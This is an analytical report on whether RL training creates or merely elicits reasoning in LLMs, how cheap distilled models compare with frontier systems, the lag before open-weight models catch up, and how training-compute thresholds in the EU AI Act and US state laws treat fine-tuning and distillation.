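*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known use of pass@k to test RL. It compares base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

The RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL model could. In the researchers' own training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.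 RL seems to have made the model commit to approaches that usually worked and drop some that occasionally worked.

Lucky guesses do not explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and 24 of 25 problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the set of tests.

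Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues found that the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 solved many more problems than the base model, however many attempts each was given. This is what we would expect if the distilled model had copied ability from R1, and it counts against Zitong Yang's claim that pretraining sets a ceiling on all post-training. But DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, far more than s1 or LIMO, so the result may not apply to them. Yue and colleagues did not give Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct hundreds of attempts at the problems that only its fine-tuned versions solve in one, a test that would settle the question for s1 and LIMO.

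*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, October 2026) extended the question to models that could already reason at length before RL. It compared 20 published RL models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their starting points and split each gain into three parts. Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer before the token limit. Reliability is the gain from being right more often among finished answers. Reach is the gain on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

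Under tight limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. When Yang gave the starting models up to 64,000 tokens, they closed most of that gap or passed the RL models. With enough room to finish, the gain was mostly in reliability. Reach accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, just five remained in that group after Yang resampled the models or read their answers.

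However, his strict definition of reach excludes any problem that the starting model never solved if it left even one attempt unfinished. Such problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain.

### Evidence that RL adds abilities

Zeng and colleagues have the clearest published counterexample to the idea that the reasoning was already in the base model. They trained Mistral-Small-24B with RL on the harder part of a standard mathematics collection, then gave the base and trained models up to 128 attempts at problems from the 2024 AIME and another American contest. The trained model led by 13 to 30 points however many attempts were allowed. The base model almost never checked its work or went back to try something else, while the trained model did so in about half of its responses.

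Yue and colleagues used Zeng and colleagues' Qwen and Llama models, but not the Mistral one. The base Mistral might have caught up with more than 128 attempts, as other base models did. Or perhaps RL adds more when pretraining hasn't taught a model to check its work and backtrack, habits that Zeng and colleagues found in the larger Qwen models even before RL. Giving both Mistral models 1,024 attempts would help decide between these explanations.

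The theory of RL shows how gains like Mistral's could arise. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) expresses the cold-start problem, in which a model that almost never succeeds earns almost no reward, as a ratio,

ξ = H / E[T],

where H is the token limit for an attempt and E[T] is the average number of tokens the model writes before its first correct solution. Suppose attempts take 4,000 tokens and one in a thousand succeeds. Then E[T] is about 4 million, and with a limit of 8,000 tokens ξ is 0.002. As ξ approaches zero, the number of attempts that training needs explodes, which accounts for the failed $7.20 runs on weak models. In the experiments behind the theory, learning was most efficient with ξ between 1.5 and 2.

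But ξ can change during training. If practice on problems within reach makes slightly harder ones solvable, the model starts to earn rewards on those too, and a long run could climb to problems that the base model would never have solved. The dispute about long RL runs is over whether this happens. Shan Yang tested it on a small scale by repeatedly training an 8-billion-parameter model on 60 hard physics problems. Its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but it got no better at the other hard problems. His runs had at most 60 updates, whereas ProRL v2, one of the 20 models he examined, had 3,000, on data that included science problems. Its developers had earlier reported that prolonged training expands the set of solvable problems. ProRL v2 accounted for two of the five physics successes that survived Yang's checks. Its reach would rise to 6.7 points if he counted the problems that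 the starting model never solved but did not always finish, by far the largest figure among the 16 models for which he made that count. These results are weak evidence, from one model, that long runs can make new problems solvable.

### Synthetic pretraining data and leaked test problems

Most of this evidence comes from one family of models, Qwen. s1 and LIMO both started from Qwen2.5, and all four pairs in ReasonMaxxer's token comparison were Qwen models. Zeng and colleagues note that Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on a great deal of synthetic data (text written by other models). They think this is why the base models already follow instructions and reflect on their own work.

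If they are right, some of the ability that a cheap fine-tune "elicits" was copied earlier, on a large scale, during pretraining. The last step would still be elicitation, but findings about Qwen might not carry over to a base model that learned only from human writing, and Mistral-Small-24B is some evidence that they do not. However, Zhang and colleagues repeated their substitution experiment with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 and recovered about 87% of the RL gain, so at least the sparse pattern is not unique to Qwen.

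The other worry is that the test problems were in the training data. Students sat the 2024 AIME early that year and solutions were soon online, months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September. A base model that had partly memorized an answer would produce it occasionally over hundreds of attempts, and fine-tuning that made it write longer responses might make it produce the answer more often. Both effects would look like latent reasoning ability.

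Researchers have tried to guard against this. Zhang and colleagues removed from their RL data every problem that duplicated one from the 2022 or 2023 AIME, but they could not do the same for Alibaba's pretraining data. Ye and colleagues built their extra tests from 2024 Chinese examinations, which makes a leak less likely but still possible. Shan Yang's study included some contest problems published after every model he tested was released, and reach was as small on those problems as on the others.

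The best check for leaked test problems is a contest held after the model's release. s1.1, the same starting model as s1 but trained on R1's traces, did as well on the 2025 AIME as the original s1 had on the 2024 one. It could not have memorized the 2025 problems from Qwen2.5's training data, because they did not exist when Alibaba trained that model. The original s1 did much worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, so leaked problems may have inflated some of the 2024 scores, but they did not create the effect.

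### Small models and the frontier

Researchers have largely established that, for models of up to 32 billion parameters on contest mathematics, short RL runs mostly make a model finish its answers and use more reliably what it could already do. They do little for a model that almost never succeeds. Large-scale distillation can add abilities the base model lacked. No one has yet measured how much of the gain from the thousand-example fine-tunes came from copying, although LIMO's gains in science and in Chinese show that a good part of the result was elicitation.

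None of these studies tested RL at the scale that leading developers use. Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer, larger-scale RL could produce a model that beats its base model when both get many attempts, and Shan Yang says much the same of his own results. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the obvious case to examine because its AIME score climbed steeply during RL. But that score measures accuracy on a single attempt, so it could have risen either because RL elicited reasoning the base model already had or because RL taught it something new. DeepSeek has published the weights of both R1-Zero and its base model, so an outside group with enough GPUs could give each a thousand attempts at the same new problems. Outsiders cannot run this test on the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because those companies do not release the base models.

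## How close cheap reasoners come to the frontier

Outsiders cannot sample the closed base models, but they can run the same tests on finished models. Many people did so in early 2025 and called the cheap reasoners competitive with the frontier, the most capable models of the day. People use "competitive" to make three different claims.

A model has dated parity if it matches an older frontier model on one benchmark, and benchmark parity if it matches today's best model on that benchmark. It has broad parity if it matches today's best model across the work people want done, much of which no benchmark covers. Dated parity is by far the easiest to reach, because the older model's score is fixed while teachers, starting models and training methods keep improving.

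s1 reached dated parity with o1-preview in mathematics but not on GPQA Diamond. Even the mathematical lead depended on the test. On the first paper of the 2025 AIME, simplescaling lists o1-preview at 37.5%, well ahead of s1, and only the later s1.1 beat it.

o1-preview was also an old yardstick by then. OpenAI had published a much better AIME score for the full o1 in the same post that introduced o1-preview, and it announced a successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, six weeks before the s1 paper. Mashable's headline nevertheless put s1 "on par with OpenAI's o1". By simplescaling's figures s1 trailed o1 by 17.7 points on the 2024 AIME and by 17.7 points again on GPQA. It came close only on MATH-500 (93.0% against 94.8%), where neither model had much room left to improve.

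VibeThinker-1.5B outscored o1 on the 2024 AIME, but only in late 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-5. All these teams tested their models mainly on contest problems, science questions and short programming tasks, so their results give almost no evidence about whether the models match frontier models more broadly.

### The frontier in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in late 2026, or about 14 points a year.

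METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks that mostly involve software. In March 2025, weeks after s1, the longest horizon was about one hour.

In a November 2026 study listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that top its index. So a cheap model could in principle broadly match the frontier and still be a poor substitute for a colleague.

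Small models are well behind the frontier. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, scores 144.9, against 159.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. At 14 points a year, that gap is about a year of progress.

The small distilled models of 2025 are further behind the frontier. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Distillation raised its GPQA score from 30.4% to 49.0% and its score on the 2024 AIME from 10% to 50.4%. They estimate that this took about 610 hours on an H100, or $1,200 at $2 an hour. The estimate is rough. It overstates the compute by counting all of the teacher's weights for every token, although only about a twentieth are used, and understates it by assuming 750 tokens per example, when s1's examples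 averaged 4,700.

Larger open-weight models have caught up with the frontier in contest mathematics but not elsewhere. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured this in July 2026 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the strongest open-weight model when it was released that June. The scores are percentages.

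| Test | GLM-5.2 (open weights) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (a mock AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing public Python projects) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a tool in another programming language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

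The gap with the closed models is within the margin of error on contest mathematics, but on PortBench the closed models score almost twice as high, possibly because CAISI keeps the test private and developers cannot tune their models to it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6. Privacy cannot fully explain the gap, because ExploitBench is public and the gap there is just as wide. Both tests require long work with tools.

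GLM-5.2 is not a cheap reasoner, since Z.ai trains its own large models and had revenue of $105 million in 2025. But cheap fine-tunes start from models like GLM-5.2, which already reaches the limit of what the AIME can measure.

### From contest problems to long tasks

Training on mathematics alone can make a small model worse at other tasks. Boizard and colleagues also tested their mathematics-trained students on general open-ended questions. The student with half a billion parameters scored 31.8% when trained without reasoning traces and 8.2% when trained with them. At 14 billion parameters the gap nearly disappeared (70.8% without traces and 69.2% with them), and the traces helped on general multiple-choice questions. A student the size of s1 is probably large enough to avoid the problem.

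Long tasks require more than a long reasoning trace. An agent is a model that works in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a file viewer or a command line, and uses the result to choose its next action. Agents are trained on trajectories, which are recordings of whole tasks that include every tool call and result.

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied LIMO's less-is-more idea to agents, using 78 tasks. Sixty came from working developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from code changes on GitHub. Four doctoral students worked through the tasks with GPT-5, repeating each one until it succeeded. The team then fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight Z.ai model with 355 billion parameters, on the 78 recorded trajectories. The model's average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten multi-stage software and research projects, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning it instead on 10,000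 examples from a public dataset gave a score of 47.8%.

The trajectories average 42,400 tokens and total about 3.3 million, fewer than the s1 training set. The final training run was probably short, though it used a far larger model than s1. The students' time and the GPT-5 queries may well have cost more than the run.

Most of the gain from the fine-tune is on AgencyBench. Across seven other tests of tool use, coding and scientific computing, it raised GLM-4.5's average from 42.1% to 45.6%. Xiao and colleagues report a larger rise, from 43.0% to 57.2%, because their averages include AgencyBench. Without command-line tools, the fine-tune raised the score only from 48.7% to 50.0%.

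AgencyBench may also be too close to the training data. The paper's example of a user query is a five-stage project to build the board game Gomoku for a web browser, ending with a strong computer opponent. One of AgencyBench's ten tasks is also to build a web-based Gomoku game, ending with an advanced computer opponent. If that query was among the 78 used for training, part of the gain came from training on a task very similar to one in the test.

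The starting model mattered here, as it did for LIMO. Fine-tuning on the same 78 trajectories raised the score of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, from 17.0% to 34.3%, still below the larger model's score before fine-tuning.

A stronger case for cheap agents comes from Ai2. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent with supervised fine-tuning alone. They spent $2,000 on generating the data and training the model, about 40 days of work for one GPU. The saving came from how they made the trajectories:

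1. They point a teacher model at a randomly chosen function in a codebase and tell it, vaguely, that the function has a certain type of bug. There are 51 types, and often no such bug exists. The teacher makes some change anyway.
2. The teacher writes up its change as if it were a normal request to the project.
3. The teacher starts afresh with only that write-up and tries to make the same change again.
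4. A program compares the two changes line by line and computes r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|, the share of lines in the first change, P₁, that reappear in the second, P₂. The team selects training data by this number.

Earlier methods planted real bugs and ran each project's test suite to check the repairs, which requires a lot of infrastructure and works only on well-tested code. Shen and colleagues found that, at the scale they tried, stricter checking made almost no difference to the trained model. As with s1's traces, which were often incorrect, the student seems to learn how to approach the work, and a wrong final result does little harm.

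SERA solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a context (the text the model can take in at once) of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000. Shen and colleagues estimate that reaching the same performance costs 26 times as much with reinforcement learning and 57 times as much with the earlier bug-planting method. According to The Decoder, Ai2 puts the cost at $400 to match earlier open-source agents and $12,000 to match leading industry models.

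SERA cost perhaps two to ten times as much as s1, counting both data generation and the final training run. These costs exclude abandoned approaches. Dettmers (2026), one of SERA's co-authors, describes two other data-generation methods the group tried first, and earlier work that raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench from 0% to 24%.

In July 2026 CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75.3% on the same benchmark and Claude Mythos Preview at 89.6%. The test conditions differ, but that can't explain a gap of 20 to 35 points. SERA does better when it specializes in a single codebase. Trained on 8,000 trajectories from one codebase, at a cost of $1,300, the student matched or beat its teacher there. Shen and colleagues say any team could use this method to outperform frontier systems on its own code, but matching or beating the teacher is not enough evidence for that claim. In general,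 they write, a student seldom gets far past its teacher, so reinforcement learning may be the only way forward at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists.

The cheap methods also work on long tasks, but they cost more than in mathematics and the resulting models fall further behind the best ones.

### Measuring the lag

The diffusion lag is the time between a model first reaching a level of ability and a wider group gaining access to that ability. Its length depends on who counts as the wider group. For open-weight models, the group is anyone who can rent a server with enough GPUs, or anyone with a gaming computer if the model is small enough.

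Epoch AI measured the open-weight lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score on that day and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times on resampled benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

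The 5% rule is generous. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, which is above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). However, its score could plausibly lie anywhere from 148 to 159, so under the 5% rule it may count as level with later models too. The average lag is four months under that rule and six months if the open model has to score strictly higher.

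CAISI runs its own tests, some of them private, and uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. A model that scores 400 points higher on the resulting scale has ten times the odds of solving a task. The lag is how much older the American model with the same score is. GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same kind of comparison for hacking skills, and separates short tasks from long simulated attacks on networks.

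Epoch AI compared models that can run on a home computer with one top gaming GPU to past frontier models on user ratings and public benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. One such GPU, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500.

| Measured by | Model or group | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open-weight models | ECI | 4 (6 by the strict rule) |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's test suite | about 8 |
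| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's test suite | about 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | hacking, short and long tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | open-weight models | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | models on one gaming GPU | public benchmarks | 6 to 12 |

AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on short tasks and one seven months older on long tasks. CAISI's scores show a similar pattern, with open models further behind on longer work. Epoch's four-month estimate probably understates the true lag, as Epoch points out, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models.

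It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for 2023 to late 2025, so on its index the lag has grown slightly. AISI found that the lag in hacking has shrunk, since earlier open models had trailed by six to ten months. A single release can change the figure a lot. CAISI found that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, 1.5 times GLM-5.2's score. Open models may be improving quickly partly by copying closed ones, in which case the lag depends partly on what the companies behind closed models let customers see.

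The gaming-GPU figure is more than a year old, but Epoch's 2026 data allow a rough update. A 35-billion-weight model compressed to four bits per weight takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on an RTX 5090. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 in February 2026, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, February 2025) and o3 (147.3, April 2025). It was therefore ten to twelve months behind, at the slow end of Epoch's range.

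### Wider access and a moving frontier

A lag of some months can persist for years even while abilities spread quickly, and a simple model explains why. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from a developer who invests i dollars in training compute. The price of hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, b = f_h(i). Algorithms turn the operations into performance, p = f_a(b). Together,

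p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i).

The curve f_c rises over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. This has an access effect, meaning that it takes less money to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, the price of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. There is also a performance effect, meaning that a fixed sum buys more performance. Well-funded developers benefit from this too, so they continue to discover new abilities first while older ones spread to everyone else.

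Epoch AI's table, which lists estimated training compute next to the scores, shows both effects. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scores between 122 and 126, depending on the version. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, used less than a sixth as much and scores 133. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, used an estimated one and a half times as much as GPT-4 and scores 142. The comparison is in operations, not dollars, so it leaves out savings from cheaper chips.

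The basic model assumes that every developer gets the same improvements and uses only models it has trained itself. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions later in the paper, and the cheap reasoners violate both. s1 needed Alibaba's weights and Google's reasoning traces. Distillation gives little benefit to a leader with no stronger teacher to learn from, so it produces a large access effect and hardly any performance effect, and the gap narrows. A better reinforcement-learning algorithm is different because the leader can use it too.

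Performance ceilings also narrow the gap. Leaders stop gaining as they approach 100% on a test, while followers keep improving until they catch up. Contest mathematics has reached that point, so parity there is weak evidence of parity on harder work. Pilz and colleagues also name two factors that widen the gap. Leaders have been raising their spending faster than anyone else, and they have largely stopped publishing their algorithms.

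### Danger levels and leads

Suppose the frontier's time horizon is 27 hours and doubles every four months (a round number close to METR's latest estimate), and that open-weight models trail by eight months and models that run on a gaming GPU by twelve. A trailing model's horizon is the frontier's divided by 2^(L/D), where L is the lag and D is the doubling time. The divisor is 2² = 4 for the open-weight models and 2³ = 8 for the models on a gaming GPU.

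| Months from now | Frontier | Open weights | One gaming GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 6.8 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 4 | 54 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 108 | 27 | 13.5 |
| 12 | 216 | 54 | 27 |
| 16 | 432 | 108 | 54 |

The table assumes that the doubling continues and that lags measured on benchmarks also hold for time horizons. The second assumption is doubtful because lags are longer on long tasks.

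Suppose some kind of harm becomes practical once a model can do 54 hours of work unaided. Frontier models reach that level in month 4, open-weight models in month 12, and models that run on home computers in month 16. From month 12, anyone who can rent the GPUs has the ability. The frontier is at 216 hours by then, but that doesn't affect what they can do. The gap between months 4 and 12 is what matters for safety, because governments and companies can use those eight months to repair software or tighten control over laboratory supplies.

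The lead is fourfold in every row, and that lead is what matters to a company or state worried about a rival. Pilz and colleagues argue that even a small lead can bring outsized rewards in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as trading or litigation.

Once weaker models become dangerous, a lead over them helps only if the leader can use it for defence. This is more hopeful in software, where a stronger model can find security holes first, but defenders have to act quickly. In October 2026, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Pilz and colleagues expect a lead to help less in biology, because even a very good model may not find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped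 to design.

Addressing the two concerns can also require opposite policies. If the frontier doubled every two months and the lag stayed at eight months, the lead over open-weight models would grow from fourfold to sixteenfold. The frontier would reach the 54-hour level in month 2 and open-weight models would reach it in month 10, two months earlier than before.

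## Training-compute thresholds and models changed after training

A government can use the months between a frontier model and the first open-weight models to match it only if it knows early which developers to examine. It can't examine them all. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 there were more than a million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open weights. Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which developers to examine. They set a threshold in operations, and a developer that trains a model with more than that takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents.

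Compute works well as a threshold because a developer has to reserve chips in advance and so knows how much it will use before it trains the model, whereas nobody can measure the model's abilities until after training. Auditors can also check the compute records afterwards, and an operation is the same unit at every company.

A compute threshold is a filter for deciding which developers to examine, not a measure of danger. Doctors use age in much the same way to decide whom to screen for cancer. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and may then require another law. A threshold fails if it regularly misses the developers that most need examining, so an impressive model below the line isn't enough to refute it.

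### The rules in force

The European Union has the lowest threshold. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The developer may contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, such as benchmark results. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10^26.

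The EU AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute. Recital 111 counts pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and any other activity meant to enhance the model's abilities before release, which includes reinforcement learning. It does not mention the compute used to train a teacher model, and Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the Act does not address distillation. However, the compute a student model's developer uses to generate training traces would presumably count as synthetic data generation.

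Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

The United States has no federal training-compute threshold. President Biden set one at 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 in 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. States have legislated instead. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a first bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and questioned in his veto message whether the number of operations was the right trigger. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

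Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a developer must count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" it makes to an earlier model. The definition does not mention teacher models or synthetic data. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Legislators raised that threshold during the bill's passage in response to its opponents, according to a California Assembly analysis. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about risk that legislators can use to write later rules.

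New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 was unusual in explicitly covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's, which has no such clause, and gave it the same $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027 and requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. All three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that California and New York impose duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have bound companies that supply compute.

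| Rule | Status | Threshold | Whether later training counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force | 10^25 | yes, including fine-tuning and synthetic data |
| Executive Order 14110 | revoked, January 2025 | 10^26 | unclear |
| California SB 1047 | vetoed, September 2024 | 10^26, and a cost above $100 million | only if the starting model was already covered and the fine-tune took at least 3 × 10^25 |
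| California SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | yes, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |

Counting later training toward a model's total compute determines whether the model exceeds the threshold, but not who has the legal duties. California's definition of a frontier developer covers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. An outsider who spends $20 fine-tuning someone else's covered model therefore has no duties under it. Europe's one-third test gives nearly the same result.

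### The s1 run and the one-third test

The s1 fine-tune shows how far a cheap run falls from these lines. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, has 32 billion weights, and Alibaba reported pretraining the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion version saw all of them, the usual rule of six operations per weight per token gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

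A third of that is about 1.2 × 10^24. The s1 run used at most 2.5 × 10^19, nearly 50,000 times less than the one-third test requires.

The true factor is larger. The 1,000 traces contain about 4.7 million tokens and the model went over them five times, so the same rule of thumb gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5 × 4.7 × 10^6) ≈ 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP,

under a fifth of the ceiling. That puts the run about 250,000 times below the test.

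Counting the rest of the project would bring the total to less than 2.5 × 10^21 operations, still several hundred times below the threshold. The rest consists of the discarded training runs (about 415 GPU-hours, or 1.5 × 10^21 operations at peak speed), the 212 million tokens of traces that Gemini wrote, and the attempts that Claude graded. Google and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models, but the traces and grading would take less than 10^21 operations even if those models used a trillion weights for every token.

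To become the provider of a modified Qwen2.5-32B, a company would have to spend roughly a third of what Alibaba spent, or $700,000 to $2.3 million on the earlier estimates. The original model's training compute is itself below 10^25 FLOP by a factor of almost three. Alibaba has the lighter, ordinary duties of a provider under the European rules, and nobody in the chain from Alibaba to the s1 team comes under the rules for systemic risk.

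For s1, a model good mainly at school contests, this is the right outcome. A safety evaluation of s1 probably would not have found a danger that an evaluation of Qwen would have missed.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, the model it started from. If an outside company had done that training on V3, the compute would have been below the one-third threshold, and the company would not have become the provider of R1. Pretraining and reinforcement learning together used about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of the European threshold and about 4% of the American ones. Yet R1 roughly matched o1, which four months earlier had been the most advanced reasoning model any company had announced.

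The estimate for R1 is probably too high, which makes the case even more awkward. R1's post-training cost $294,000, which buys 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. In that time, the GPUs would perform 5.3 × 10^23 operations at peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and far fewer in practice.

### The argument that thresholds have stopped working

Critics of thresholds don't all make the same argument, but the case that follows from cheap reasoning has four steps.

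1. A threshold on training compute is a useful filter only while models with more training compute are generally more capable.
2. Developers now gain a lot of ability from small amounts of compute spent after pretraining.
3. They also gain ability from compute that the rules leave out, above all the compute used to train teachers.
4. So models as capable as the ones the rules were written for will fall below the line, whether or not anyone intends it, and regulators will overlook their developers.

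Writers at Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind's policy newsletter give the fullest statement of the middle steps in a joint article. They write that pretraining made up 90–99% of all training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act, so the total worked tolerably well as a stand-in for ability. They now see three problems. First, an operation used for reasoning training can raise ability far more than one used for pretraining. Second, developers use compute in ways that fall outside the two stages regulators add up. Third, a finished model can do more once someone connects it to tools. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, gives a model access to files and a command line, which makes it a much better programmer without further training. The compute used to run a model adds to this third problem.

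The critics are right about the third problem, and right that it proves little. Compute thresholds never accounted for tools. This doesn't hurt a regulator that uses compute to choose which developers to examine and then tests their models with tools attached. It is a problem for a regulator that treats the compute figure as the assessment, but that regulator already had the same problem in 2023.

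### How small the reasoning stage is

The evidence for the second step is easiest to judge as a share of the original training. The first row below is the s1 fine-tune, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates for reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | Original training (FLOP) | Reasoning stage (FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | at most 2.5 × 10^19 | 0.0007% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | over 4 × 10^23 | about 4 × 10^19 | under 0.01% |
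| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 4 × 10^25 | about 1.5 × 10^23 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | up to 6 × 10^23 | up to 18% |

The estimate for Phi-4-reasoning shows how rough such figures are. Microsoft updated the model 90 times, each time on 64 problems with eight attempts per problem. Epoch AI estimated from the midpoint of a chart that an average attempt was about 10,000 tokens long, which gives 460 million tokens in total. At six operations per token for each of the model's 14 billion weights, that comes to 4 × 10^19 operations. For Nvidia's model, Epoch started from the company's figure of 140,000 GPU-hours and assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak.

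Of the models in the table, Llama-Nemotron Ultra matters most for the law. Nvidia built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the European compute threshold. Epoch AI rates its benchmark scores as level with those of R1 and o1. Nvidia would have had to use almost 90 times as much compute for reinforcement learning to meet the one-third test.

These shares understate the total compute used to develop the models' reasoning ability. Before reinforcement learning, Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia fine-tuned its model on traces from R1. A small share in the second stage can therefore mean that the developer copied the compute-intensive part from another model.

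The joint article also compares GPT-4o with o1 at its highest reasoning setting. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH collection. The article estimates that the extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This would be the best example if it were confirmed, but OpenAI has not said whether o1 was built from GPT-4o or published the compute, and part of the gain comes from letting o1 think longer when it runs.

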